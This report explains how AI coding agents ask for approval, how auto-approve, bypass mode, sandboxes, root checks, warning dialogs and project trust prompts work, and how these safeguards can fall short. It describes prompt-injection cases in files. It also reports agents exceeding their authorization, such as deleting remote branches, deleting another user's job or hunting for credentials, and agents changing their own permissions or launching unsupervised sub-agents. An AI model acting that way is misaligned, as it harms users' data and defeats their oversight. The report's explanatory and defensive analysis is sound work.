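# The hurdles agent tools place before auto-approve, and what they do to its use

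## How agent tools ask for approval and how the asking is switched off

An agent tool is a product in which a language model edits files, runs commands or calls online services on a user's behalf. Examples include Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's code editor VS Code. These tools work on the user's real files, and a wrong command can delete or leak them, so many tools show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a single risky action before it runs. Users can also turn off some or almost all of these prompts. Auto-approve is any setting under which actions run without a permission prompt, and a hurdle is anything a vendor or an administrator requires before a user can switch auto-approve on.

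Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found approval of individual actions in 15, limits on the agent's reach (which folders, which network addresses) in 16, and written rules for its behavior in 14. They judge, without having measured it, that none of these is both easy on the user and strongly protective. In their view, approving every action protects well but wears people out until they click yes without reading.

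### One command from proposal to execution

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a bug, and the model's next step is to run the project's tests. The model cannot run them itself, so it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the command-line shell) and a command (`npm test`). The Claude Code program receives the request and uses its permission rules to determine what happens to it. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so written instructions can change what the model attempts but not what the program allows.

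In Manual mode, the program first compares the command with the user's saved rules. It checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. If no rule matches, the program still runs the command without asking if it is on a built-in list of read-only commands, such as the command for listing a folder's contents. `npm test` is not on that list, so a permission prompt appears. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for this command; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. If the user says yes, the program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then proposes its next action. If the user says no without giving a reason, the agent stops and waits, but if the user adds a reason, the agent can take it into account and continue.

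The prompt shows the text of the command, which may not reveal what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has registered under the name "test". The prompt looks the same even if someone, or the agent itself, has changed that script.

Two of the four answers reduce later prompts. "Don't ask again" saves an allow rule, which lets one command or a family of commands run without a prompt. The rule applies in future sessions anywhere in the same repository (the project's version-controlled folder). If the user chooses it for `npm test`, the next `npm test` runs without a prompt. Other commands still prompt, and if the model chains the tests to a second command, Claude Code checks each part separately. How much a rule allows depends on how the user words it. A rule for `git log *` covers a single harmless subcommand of the version-control program git, while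 `git *` covers everything git can do. A rule for every Python command allows nearly everything, since a Python script can do whatever the shell can.

The answer that switches to auto mode puts the session in a model-reviewed mode, in which a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides instead of the user whether most risky actions may run. An existing narrow rule for `npm test` still applies, so the tests start without review. Without such a rule, the command goes to the classifier. If the classifier allows it, the tests run without a prompt. If the classifier blocks it, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. On entering the mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because commands under that rule would never reach the classifier.

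In VS Code's version, Assisted permissions, a call that the judging model does not approve goes to the user for confirmation, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. In Claude Code, most such calls go back to the agent instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier that reviews actions blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The second sample is small, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but arguably a step back for people who read every prompt carefully.

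In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the starting mode for new sessions on individual and team plans. Current versions start in it on every plan, both in the terminal and in VS Code. This makes one finding of Wang and colleagues out of date. In April they found no production system that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

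Bypass mode, called Allow all in VS Code, automatically approves practically all actions, with no reviewer in the user's place. A command such as `npm test` runs as soon as the model proposes it, so allow rules no longer matter. In Claude Code, deny rules still block, ask rules still prompt, and by default the program still intervenes when it recognizes a command that would delete the user's home folder or the root of the file system. But a deny rule matches the command as written, so it can miss the same program started in another form.

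### What the prompt should catch

The first danger is the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic separates overeager behavior, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, such as assuming a shared resource is a private test copy. In one example from its internal incident log, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" issued a command to delete branches on the remote server that matched a pattern, when the user may have meant only local copies. Another, asked to "cancel my job", picked the closest name on a computing cluster and tried to delete that job, which could have been a colleague's. A third met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. None of these cases involved an attacker. A user who read the approval prompt could have compared the command with what they intended,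 while the classifier has to infer that intention from the conversation.

The second danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or the output of another program, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. For example, a hidden line in a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation". The permission prompt would then show a command that uploads the password file to an unfamiliar server, and the user could tell that the command is wrong without having seen the hidden line.

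How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. In a test that Anthropic commissioned and paid for, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded under Full Access (the bypass mode) and 5.83% under Auto-review (the model-reviewed mode). Against the Claude models, the averages were 0.09% in bypass mode and zero in auto mode. Auto-review therefore cut the success rate in Codex by about two thirds, while auto mode had little to add because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The test did not include people answering permission prompts, so it does not show how many attacks they would catch.

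An approval prompt can stop a harmful command only if the user reads it. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless, but approving so often makes it easy to fall into the habit of saying yes.

### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox is a technical limit on which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Claude Code has one, but it is off by default. When a user turns it on, the operating system confines each shell command and every process the command starts. By default, they can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they need separate approval to contact a new network domain.

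If the script run by `npm test` contains malicious code that tries to alter a file elsewhere in the user's home folder, approval doesn't help, because the user saw and approved only a test run. The sandbox still stops the write. Anthropic explains that permission decisions are based on the text of a command before it runs, while the operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, even when the command does more than its name suggests. Microsoft also treats the two as separate layers, and an enabled sandbox in VS Code keeps restricting terminal commands under Allow all. A user in bypass mode inside a tight sandbox may therefore be running less risk than one who approves every command by hand with no sandbox.

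Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in file editor, web tools and connected services run outside it, so Anthropic does not consider it sufficient for fully unattended work. The sandbox and the approval setting also affect each other. Unless the user or an administrator has disabled this, the agent may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, with a prompt in Manual mode and without one in bypass mode. Turning on the sandbox is itself a form of auto-approve, because Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without a prompt by default. Codex's Full Access setting removes both the approval prompts and the limits on disk and network access.

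### Kinds of hurdle

Hurdles differ in what they demand of the person who wants auto-approve.

| What it demands | Example | How often the user meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a warning | An acknowledgement dialog, which the user must accept before Claude Code's bypass mode or VS Code's Allow all starts | Usually once |
| Effort | Claude Code offers bypass mode only in sessions that started with it enabled | At each launch, unless the user has made it the default |
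| A particular environment | An environment check: on Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses bypass mode to the all-powerful root account outside a recognized sandbox | At every start |
| Trust in a project | A project trust prompt, which the user must accept before allow rules supplied by the project take effect | Usually once per folder or repository |
| Someone else's authority | A managed setting, deployed by an organization, that blocks a mode and that users cannot override | Always in force |

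The left-hand column lists what each hurdle nominally requires, but a person can get past some of them with less. For example, a user can accept a warning with one keypress, and the program cannot tell whether anyone read it. A managed setting is different because a user cannot meet its requirement alone.

A one-time hurdle affects only a single decision. A user who accepted the warning in March is not asked again in October, whatever they are working on by then. A repeated hurdle takes effort each time, although people can get used to it, as they do with permission prompts.

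It also matters whether the software enforces a requirement or the vendor only recommends it. Anthropic advises users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers (walled-off spaces for running software) or virtual machines, but the program itself only refuses to run the mode as root. Someone using an ordinary laptop account with no isolation therefore passes the check despite ignoring the advice.

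Vendors also disagree about which modes need a hurdle. VS Code shows a warning the first time a user selects Assisted permissions, while Claude Code switches to auto mode without confirmation.

A hurdle can affect both uptake, meaning the share of users or sessions in which a mode is used, and screening, meaning which users get through. Screening can vary while uptake stays the same, so a count of users can miss the difference. Suppose 100 users want bypass mode, of whom 30 understand what it removes and work in a container, and 70 do neither. A hurdle that turns away half of each group leaves 50 users, 30% of them prepared, the same share as before. A hurdle that turns away 50 of the unprepared and nobody else also leaves 50 users, but 60% of them are prepared. If the careful people are the ones who take warnings seriously, a hurdle might turn away 25 from each group, leaving 50 users of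 whom 10% are prepared.

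## Warning dialogs that must be accepted once

An acknowledgement dialog is the easiest hurdle to get past, since one keypress is enough and the program stores the answer. How much that answer means depends mainly on when the warning appears and how broadly the program applies a single acceptance, both of which differ between products.

### Claude Code's bypass mode from launch onward

Claude Code users can switch to bypass mode during a session only if they enabled it at launch, either with a command-line option or by having set bypass as their default mode. Some launch options start the session in bypass mode, while another only adds it to the modes the user can switch to later. The best-known option, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, includes a warning in its name.

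The first time someone starts an interactive session with the mode enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog asking them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. They have usually not typed a task yet, so they must decide before they know which commands it will involve. If they decline, Claude Code exits. If they accept, it writes an entry to the settings file in their home folder so that later sessions skip the dialog. Deleting the entry or changing it to false brings the dialog back.

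Accepting the dialog therefore has a more lasting effect than declining it. Anthropic describes no record of a refusal, and the dialog appears whenever Claude Code finds no acceptance, so a user who declines should see it again on the next attempt. By contrast, if a user's own settings start sessions in a mode other than auto, Claude Code asks once, on most plans, whether to change to auto mode, and a user who says no keeps the old setting.

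Anthropic's *Settings reference* shows that Claude Code records acceptance as a single true-or-false value, without a date, a project or the version of the warning that the user saw. Accepting the dialog sets this value for all of the user's projects. Claude Code could instead store consent for one project, because interactive sessions also honor the value in a project's local settings file. Claude Code ignores the value in the settings file that a project shares with everyone who downloads it, so a repository's author cannot accept the warning for other people. An organization can accept it for its staff through a managed setting, and they then never see the dialog.

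The consent is also stored in a file, and the agent can edit files. Claude Code treats its settings folder as protected, so a saved allow rule does not approve changes there. In Manual mode the user gets a prompt, and in auto mode the classifier reviews the write. By default the classifier also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's terminal window. Anthropic counts such keystrokes as the agent changing its own permissions or oversight.

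### Sessions with nobody at the screen

Many sessions have nobody present to answer a dialog. Claude Code shows no warning dialog in non-interactive runs, where a script gives it a task and collects the result. Whoever wrote the script had to request bypass mode explicitly, but may never have seen the warning.

Claude Code is stricter about background sessions, which keep working while the user does something else. It refuses to start one in bypass mode if it finds no acceptance of the dialog in the user's own settings or in managed settings, and the user must first accept the dialog in an interactive session. If the only acceptance is in a project's local file, the background session starts in Manual mode instead.

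Anthropic does not explain why it treats the two kinds of session differently. A likely reason is that non-interactive runs often happen on automated build machines, many of them created fresh for each job. A new machine would have no record of consent, so requiring one would stop the job. A background session more often runs on a computer where the user can be asked for consent.

The missing dialog matters more when an agent, rather than a person, starts the run. An agent could launch a second agent non-interactively with bypass mode on, and no human would see a warning. In Manual mode, the launch command would normally bring up a permission prompt. In auto mode, the classifier blocks such launches by default, treating them as the start of an agent loop without human approval or a sandbox.

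### What the acceptance covers

Enabling bypass mode also weakens Claude Code's plan mode, although accepting responsibility for unchecked actions sounds like consent to bypass mode alone. In plan mode, the agent may research and propose changes but may not edit the project until the user approves the plan. Anthropic does not enforce that ban in an interactive terminal session where bypass is available. The model still has instructions not to edit, but if it attempts an edit anyway, the edit runs without a prompt. This is true even if the user enabled bypass mode only to have it available and never switched to it.

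Bypass mode also lets the agent write immediately to files that other modes protect, including the project's Git folder and the user's shell startup files. A change to a startup file can affect every terminal the user opens afterwards, even after the session ends. A user can sincerely accept responsibility for the agent's actions without knowing that it can change these files.

What bypass mode permits has also changed over time, but users who accepted the dialog before the changes have not had to accept it again. The mode still shows a few prompts, including one for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. Recent versions of Claude Code deny such a command if nobody answers within two minutes, and a still newer version has a separate switch that removes the prompt. The new switch has a different kind of warning, a line at the start of each session that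 shows whether the switch is in effect and requires no response.

### VS Code's warnings at each first choice

Microsoft puts a warning on each of the several ways to turn on auto-approve in VS Code. The user must confirm a dialog when they first select Assisted permissions, when they first select Allow all or Autopilot, and when they first turn on a global setting that approves tool calls in every workspace. Autopilot approves everything that Allow all does, retries after errors, and answers questions that would otherwise make the agent wait for the user.

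A permission level applies only to the current chat session. Each new session starts at the user's default level, which is Manual unless the user or an administrator has changed it. Someone whose default is Manual must select Allow all in each session where they want it, but they see the warning only the first time. The global auto-approve setting stays on until someone turns it off, and Microsoft recommends the session-level choice for people who do not need auto-approve everywhere.

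Microsoft does not say where VS Code stores these acceptances or how a user can bring the warnings back. A command clears all saved tool approvals, but its description does not mention the warnings. It is also unclear whether accepting the warning for Allow all covers Autopilot. Sessions that run in a separate working copy of the project always use Allow all, but the documentation does not specify whether starting one opens the dialog.

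The two vendors differ most over model-reviewed modes. Claude Code shows only a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode, while VS Code, where Microsoft kept Manual as the default, still asks for confirmation. An older, unofficial copy of Claude Code's settings documentation, kept by brewpirate, refers to an "opt-in prompt" for auto mode, where Anthropic now writes of a one-time notice. If the wording reflects what users saw, Anthropic replaced a request for consent with an announcement. That would fit its decision to make auto mode the default, since a vendor can hardly ask every new user to accept a warning about the default mode.

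### Why Microsoft added a warning in September 2025

The global setting existed for several versions before it had a dialog. In Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the notes for the 11 September release, the VS Code team gave two reasons for adding one. They had observed users enabling the setting "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", and some users thought they had to turn it on before they could auto-approve terminal commands, though this was never required.

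The new release showed a warning, which the team called "deservedly scary-looking", the first time a user tried to use global auto-approve. The user could then back out and disable the setting. Microsoft also added the word "global" to the setting's name and did not carry over old choices, so everyone who had turned it on, deliberately or by accident, had to turn it on again.

These measures suit the second problem better than the first. The new name and the warning can both correct the mistake of someone who only wanted terminal commands approved, and a narrower setting does what that person needs. Someone who understands the setting but has not thought about the consequences is harder to reach, since they can dismiss a frightening dialog as quickly as they changed the setting. The release notes give no figures on how many people turned the setting back on after the reset, which would have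 been a rare measure of how many had chosen it on purpose.

In that release, the warning appeared when VS Code first tried to use the setting, so it could also alert someone who had copied a settings file from a colleague or a blog post without noticing what was in it. The same release added a separate, explicit opt-in for terminal auto-approve, and GitHub (2025), which makes Copilot, listed improved security warnings for terminal auto-approve among the highlights.

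Six months later, GitHub (2026) announced commands that toggle global auto-approval from the chat box, and recommended using them with the terminal sandbox. Microsoft now documents these commands as applying only to the current session, with matching commands to switch back. Over a year, the setting gained a warning and a faster switch, and the scope of that switch narrowed from every workspace to one session.

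### Warnings in names and labels

Codex appears to warn users more through wording than through dialogs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, describes no acknowledgement dialog for full access, though Codex may still show one. It labels the option "Elevated Risk" and "not recommended", and the option's full name describes it as dangerously bypassing approvals and the sandbox.

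OpenAI's labels and Anthropic's dialog cover different dangers. In Codex, a user can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox, and OpenAI lists a read-only setup of this kind among the ordinary combinations. It gives its strongest label to the option that removes both the prompts and the sandbox, and it also puts a risk label on network access for commands. Anthropic's dialog concerns the missing permission checks and appears whether or not the user works inside an isolated environment. For someone who runs an agent in a locked-down container, OpenAI's labels describe the remaining danger more accurately.

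A warning in an option's name has an advantage over a dialog: users see it every time they type the option, and so does anyone who later reads the script. Codex weakens this advantage by also accepting `--yolo`, short for "you only live once", as an alias for its long and alarming option. The word suggests recklessness but doesn't indicate what the user is losing. CodeNote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*, a comparison on a personal blog, lists "yolo" as the name of the full-autonomy mode in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

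Anthropic's desktop app has used a different form of consent from its terminal program. When bypass mode first came to the app, VibeCodeHQ's *Claude Code Desktop Gets YOLO Mode* reported a dialog with two buttons, one to cancel and one to enable the mode until the user started a new session. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, by September 2026 individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans had to allow the mode in the app's settings before using it, and the app remembered the mode a user picked for each folder. Remembering the mode seems inconsistent with consent that ends with the session, so Anthropic may have changed or dropped the original dialog.

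### The dialogs side by side

The risks column for VS Code follows Microsoft's documentation, which may differ from the wording of the dialogs. The table includes Claude Code's auto mode for comparison, although its notice does not require consent.

| Mode | What triggers the warning | Risk it concerns | Scope of the choice | How long the answer lasts | How the user withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
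| Claude Code, bypass mode in the terminal | First interactive session with the mode enabled | Responsibility for actions taken without permission checks | All of the user's projects on that machine | Until someone removes the record | Delete the stored entry or set it to false |
| Claude Code, auto mode | First session in the mode (notice only) | None to accept; the notice describes the mode | Not applicable | Claude Code shows the notice once | Switch to another mode |
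| VS Code, Assisted permissions | First selection | The judging model can make mistakes | Current chat session | No expiry stated | Choose another level; no stated way to restore the warning |
| VS Code, Allow all or Autopilot | First selection | Destructive edits, commands and external calls without confirmation | Current chat session for Allow all | No expiry stated | Choose another level or mode; no stated way to restore the warning |
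| VS Code, global setting | First time the user enables it | Loss of confirmation in every workspace | All workspaces | No expiry stated | Turn the setting off; no stated way to restore the warning |

### What one acceptance can establish

At best, a stored acceptance shows that somebody saw a warning and chose to go on. The dialog is still useful because it separates people who wanted the mode from those who would have entered it by accident, and it gives anyone who misunderstood the setting a chance to stop.

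A record of acceptance does not show that the user read the warning, since the dialogs, as Anthropic and Microsoft describe them, do not test understanding. In Claude Code, the user may not even have seen the dialog, because an organization may have supplied the recorded value. That value also has no date, so it would be poor evidence in a later dispute over what the user had agreed to.

Suppose a developer accepts the dialog while building a personal website, where the worst outcome is an evening's lost work. Months later, they open their employer's billing system on the same laptop. Their earlier acceptance still applies, so the warning doesn't reappear, although the risks are now different. They still have to choose bypass mode again if they must request it at each launch, but not if they have made it the default.

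Claude Code stores the answer in the user's home folder, and a newly built container normally has its own home folder without that entry. A developer who follows Anthropic's advice and starts each interactive session in a fresh container may therefore see the warning repeatedly, while one who works directly on a laptop, where the risk is greater, sees it once.

### The case for asking only once

Showing the warning at every launch would seem to fix most of this, but someone who starts a dozen sessions a day would soon learn to dismiss it without reading it. People can fall into the same habit with permission prompts.

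*--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, an essay published by the software company Granola, describes how approving an agent's actions becomes a habit. The author approves the writing of a script, then its first run, then a correction and a second run. Each approval is reasonable, but after a handful of them the author is saying yes because the last ten were fine. In the author's view, the result is bypass mode in practice, except that a person still has to sit at the keyboard.

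This is one person's account of permission prompts, which may appear many times an hour. A warning at launch would appear less often, but it would have the same wording each time, so the user would have no reason to read it twice. A permission prompt at least shows a new command each time. Experiments on warnings in other software have measured how quickly attention declines, and they are a better guide than either argument alone.

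Vendors can also remind users without asking them anything. Claude Code displays a notice in its status bar while bypass mode is on, and since the September 2025 release VS Code has shown in the chat which rule approved a terminal command. Such indicators help users who have forgotten which mode they are in, but do less for those who never understood what the mode removes.

A tool could also ask again only when something has changed, such as when the user first enables the mode in a new project or an update widens what the mode allows. Microsoft did something close to this in 2025, when it discarded everyone's earlier choice after seeing how people used the setting. Asking once per project would have stopped the developer in the example before the agent touched the billing system. But a new project is only a rough sign of higher stakes. A consultant who opens five small test projects in a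 day would get five warnings when little is at risk. The tool would also give no warning when a colleague adds the production password to a project the user approved months ago.

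## Refusal to run as root or outside a container

Unlike a warning that the user accepts, an environment check can change what the agent can reach, because it restricts where a mode may run.

Root is the account on Linux and macOS that can read, change or delete almost any file, and the `sudo` command runs another program with root's powers. A container gives the programs inside it their own set of files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host, the computer it runs on. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which separates it more strongly from the host.

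### What the check tests

On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to run in bypass mode as root or under `sudo`. Anthropic exempts recognized sandboxes, but its description of the check does not define "recognized". An ordinary container does not seem to qualify automatically, since Anthropic cites this refusal when it tells users to run their container or virtual machine as a non-root user.

The check is most useful when a command goes badly wrong. An agent clearing a build folder might mistakenly issue a command that deletes `/usr`, where the system keeps most of its programs. The operating system refuses the deletion under an ordinary account, but under root it succeeds and the machine may stop working. Claude Code's own safeguard against deleting critical folders covers only two deletion commands, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some uses of them. File permissions still apply to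 commands the safeguard misses, because they don't depend on recognizing the command's text. On a shared server, they also protect other people's files.

The documented check happens when the mode starts, so a command the agent issues later could still gain root privileges if the user's account can run `sudo` without a password.

Even without those powers, the agent can do serious harm, because a developer's most valuable files, such as source code, personal documents, and the keys to remote servers, usually belong to their ordinary account. The Gnosis Research Center, a research group at the Illinois Institute of Technology, lists four mistakes an agent might make in bypass mode: a bad deletion, an overwritten file, a force-push (which replaces the history of a branch on a shared server), and an unwanted system package. Of these, only installing a system package normally needs root. Running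 as an ordinary user limits a bad deletion to that user's files, but it doesn't prevent a force-push or stop a prompt injection from making the agent send the user's cloud password to an attacker.

### Advice that the software does not enforce

Anthropic's advice to run bypass mode only in isolation is much stricter than its check, and refers to environments "without internet access". Anthropic also acknowledges that a standard container setup shared by a team is only a convention, because Claude Code does not require a container. These are the results of the documented check:

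| Where Claude Code runs | Ordinary account | Root |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the user's computer | Starts, against Anthropic's advice | Refuses |
| In a container it does not recognize as a sandbox | Starts | Refuses, although the user has isolated the agent |
| In a recognized sandbox | Starts | Starts |

Anthropic does not explain why Claude Code tests for root rather than isolation. One likely reason is that a program can reliably find out which account it is running under. Isolation is harder to test because it is a matter of degree. A container protects very little if it gives the agent access to the user's whole home folder. To test isolation properly, Claude Code would have to inspect which folders the container shares with the host, which credentials it holds and which network addresses it can reach.

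*Running Claude Code in Docker*, from the chip-design software project OpenROAD, describes the project's script for starting Claude Code in bypass mode inside a container. (Docker is a program for building and running containers.) According to OpenROAD, the agent cannot affect the host beyond the shared project folder. But the script also makes the user's Claude credentials available inside the container, and Anthropic warns that a malicious project can steal credentials stored there. A check that only tested whether Claude Code was in a container would accept this setup, which can limit damage to the host's files but leaves the credentials exposed.

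### Containers that run as root

Many containers run programs as root unless whoever built them chose another account. This is convenient because installing software inside the container often requires root, but it also means that the root check can stop people who have isolated the agent.

*Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed* (2026) describes a typical reason for wanting bypass mode in a container. Claude Code asked permission for every file read and write, even though the agent had a clear task and its user controlled the container. Claude Code refuses bypass mode if such a container runs as root, but a colleague using an ordinary laptop account passes the check, even if the agent can reach years of documents and several sets of keys there.

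Refusing root inside a container still has some value, because containers share the host's kernel and a process that breaks out can do more harm if it was already running as root. Loriedo, Banerjee and Buziuk (2025), in *Run privileged commands more securely in OpenShift Dev Spaces*, warn that containers with root privileges may compromise the host, intentionally or not. OpenShift is Red Hat's platform for running containers on shared clusters, where an escape could affect other people's work.

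The misfire is therefore more serious for some dangers than for others. Running an agent as root in a container with one copy of a project is much safer than running it under an ordinary account on a laptop full of personal files, if the danger is an ordinary mistake such as deleting the wrong folder. But root makes the container more dangerous than it needs to be if there is a deliberate attack on the host. The check addresses such attacks, but ordinary mistakes probably happen far more often.

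Other software handles root less strictly. Composer installs PHP packages, and its plugins can run their own code. Composer's *How do I install untrusted packages safely?* explains that since version 2.4.2, Composer has disabled plugins when it runs as root without any sign that the user intended this. In an interactive session, it asks whether to continue. Claude Code could similarly start with permission prompts on instead of refusing to start. That would help someone at the keyboard, but in an unattended job nobody could answer the prompts, and Claude Code would deny every action that needed approval. An immediate refusal at least makes the cause clear. Asking for confirmation, as Composer does, would also make the check another warning that users can dismiss with one keypress.

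### The dev container Anthropic supplies

Anthropic addresses the misfire with an example dev container, a container definition that VS Code and similar editors can build and open. It runs Claude Code under a non-root account, so bypass mode passes the root check. It also includes a firewall that blocks outgoing connections except to the addresses that Claude Code and the developer's tools need. A short list of permitted addresses is the closest a working session can get to having no internet access, because Claude Code has to contact the service that runs the model.

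The firewall guards against a danger that the root check does not. Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both file and network access, because without network limits a compromised agent could send out the keys it can read, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

Anthropic's *Development containers* also offers a short addition to an existing container definition, which installs Claude Code without requiring the firewall. With a non-root account, both versions pass the check, but data can leave much more easily without the firewall.

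Even in the full version, the container shares the project folder with the host, so the agent's edits and deletions there take effect on the developer's own disk. If the agent changes a build script and the developer later runs it outside the container, it runs with the developer's full access. Anthropic recommends keeping server keys and cloud credential files out of the container, and using access tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository.

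Anthropic's advice is also not entirely consistent. Anthropic says that a container with this firewall supports unattended work in bypass mode, but elsewhere it tells users to keep dev containers for trusted repositories and to monitor what Claude does. Someone who leaves the agent running overnight, as the first piece of advice allows, isn't monitoring it.

Containers on cloud machines carry further risks. By default, recent versions of Anthropic's auto mode block attempts to request the cloud machine's credentials, read the host's credentials, or scan neighboring containers, which suggests that not every container prevents these attempts. In bypass mode no classifier reviews them, so the container's own configuration has to stop them.

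Following the advice to use a container also takes work. Warski, a software developer, wanted Claude Code to work on an issue alone, but ruled out running bypass mode directly on his machine, partly because the agent might leak his private server key. He tried dev containers instead and found that setting one up to run in bypass mode by default was "not so trivial". Warski was willing to do that work, but the root check gives unwilling laptop users no reason to do it, because they already pass the check.

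### Products that tie auto-approve to a sandbox

A product can avoid this problem by tying the reduction in prompts to a technical restriction. In Claude Code, for example, users get fewer prompts when they turn on the built-in sandbox, which restricts the agent.

According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of June 2026, sandboxed commands could by default read nearly the whole computer, including the folders where developers keep server keys and cloud credentials. The network limits make it harder to send those files elsewhere, but a user who approves a new address for one purpose may also make it possible to send them there.

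If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a Linux machine lacks a required package, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, whereas the root check stops Claude Code from starting. The normal prompts still provide some protection in Manual mode, but in bypass mode the user would have neither prompts nor a sandbox. A user or administrator can turn on a setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start when the sandbox is unavailable.

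Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, still a research preview, is stricter. It confines the whole Claude Code process, not only shell commands. Without a settings file, it blocks network access and limits writing to a few folders. It refuses to start if the settings file is invalid.

According to Microsoft, Codex's ordinary preset, Default Permissions, lets the agent edit project files and run routine local commands without asking, but the agent asks before it uses the internet or anything outside the project. A user can therefore avoid most prompts on routine work without choosing Full Access.

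VS Code mostly separates auto-approval from sandboxing, and selecting Allow all does not require a sandbox. In Copilot sessions, however, VS Code can approve a sandboxed command before it checks the user's terminal rules, so the command may run without a prompt even if a rule requires one. This makes sense if the sandbox contains every harm the user had in mind, but the user may have written the rule for another reason, such as wanting to see each database change.

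Docker ties bypass mode to isolation most closely. Docker's *Claude Code* describes a sandbox that launches Claude Code in bypass mode by default, so users don't have to set up the isolation themselves. Anthropic describes Docker's sandboxes as small virtual machines. The login credentials stay outside the sandbox. The sandbox also ignores the settings in the user's home folder on the host, so personal deny rules stored there do not apply inside it. Users who rely on such rules would need to put them in the project's settings.

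### Deterring use and limiting damage

A hurdle can reduce harm by keeping people out of a mode or by making the mode safer for those who use it. Suppose 100 people use bypass mode and lose an average of one day's work each per year to the agent's mistakes. A warning that turns away 10 of them would cut the total loss to 90 days, while a requirement that turns away nobody but halves each person's loss would cut it to 50. The warning would still look more effective if we counted only how many people use the mode.

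The root check can limit damage even if the developer never learns why root is dangerous. A developer who switches to an ordinary account after the refusal still gets bypass mode, but an accident can no longer easily destroy the operating system. Developers can also work around the check, which leaves the original risk in place.

Refusing to run as root probably does little for most individual developers, who already use an ordinary account and never trigger the check. It matters more on servers, automated build machines and containers, where root is common. Requiring real isolation would affect many more people and protect more of their files, but everyone who wanted the mode would have to do the setup work Warski described. Including the sandbox in the product, as Docker does, removes much of that work.

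Local boundaries don't limit every kind of damage. The developer who was tired of prompts in a container also reported a more serious problem. A silent push from a separate working copy ended up on main, the project's primary branch. An agent needs access to the remote server to publish code, and a container that allows this access also allows mistaken pushes. Auto mode also permits pushes to main by default. A branch protection rule on the server can reject the push wherever the agent runs.

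## Project trust prompts and limits on who may switch the mode on

Root checks and containers concern the machine an agent runs on, so a developer can follow all of Anthropic's advice about isolation and still open a repository that a stranger wrote. Developers indicate whether they trust a project in a separate trust prompt, usually shown once per folder or repository. Related rules determine whether the project's own files, or the agent itself, may switch auto-approve on.

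### What a repository can bring with it

A repository can contain settings for the editor or agent tool, and instructions that the agent reads when a session starts. It can also contain hooks, which are commands that the tool runs automatically at set moments, such as before each action, and definitions of MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. These files let one person set everything up for a team, but a stranger's repository can contain the same kinds of file.

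The problem is older than agent tools. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021), a post on the VS Code team's blog, explains how ordinary editor features can run a project's code without the user noticing. Starting the debugger may first run a build step that contains an unrelated command, and the editor may load a code checker from the project's folder instead of the user's own copy. Microsoft at first added a separate warning for each risky feature. Users then saw several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project, and the team had to add another whenever someone found a new weakness. The Workspace Trust feature replaced these prompts with one question about the folder.

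With agents, text alone can now also cause harm. Microsoft's current *Workspace Trust* documentation warns that an agent may read any file in a project and that any of those files could contain a prompt injection. Accepting a trust prompt may also cover more than the user expects. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, a single decision can apply to both a workspace and its MCP server configuration.

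### From opening a folder to refusing trust

When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder in VS Code, the editor starts in Restricted Mode and shows a banner. The developer can read and edit files, but VS Code disables agents, debugging, many extensions and some of the project's settings. If the developer tries to open a terminal or run one of the project's tasks (scripts the project defines for the editor), VS Code asks whether they trust the folder. If they cancel, the folder stays restricted. Trusting a folder also trusts its subfolders.

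VS Code recently began letting users browse a folder before deciding whether to trust it, a change GitHub (2026) listed among the improvements in the editor's June releases. Previously, a dialog prompted users to decide as soon as the folder opened.

VS Code also trusts some places without a prompt, including a running Docker container that the user attaches to. Microsoft reasons that users should already trust such managed environments. But even a container run by someone the user trusts can still hold a stranger's code.

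Claude Code shows a trust dialog that lists the allow rules in the project's settings and any extra folders those settings would open to the agent. It applies none of these until the user accepts. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent. Trust covers the whole repository except other repositories nested inside it. If the user starts Claude Code in their home folder, trust lasts only for that session.

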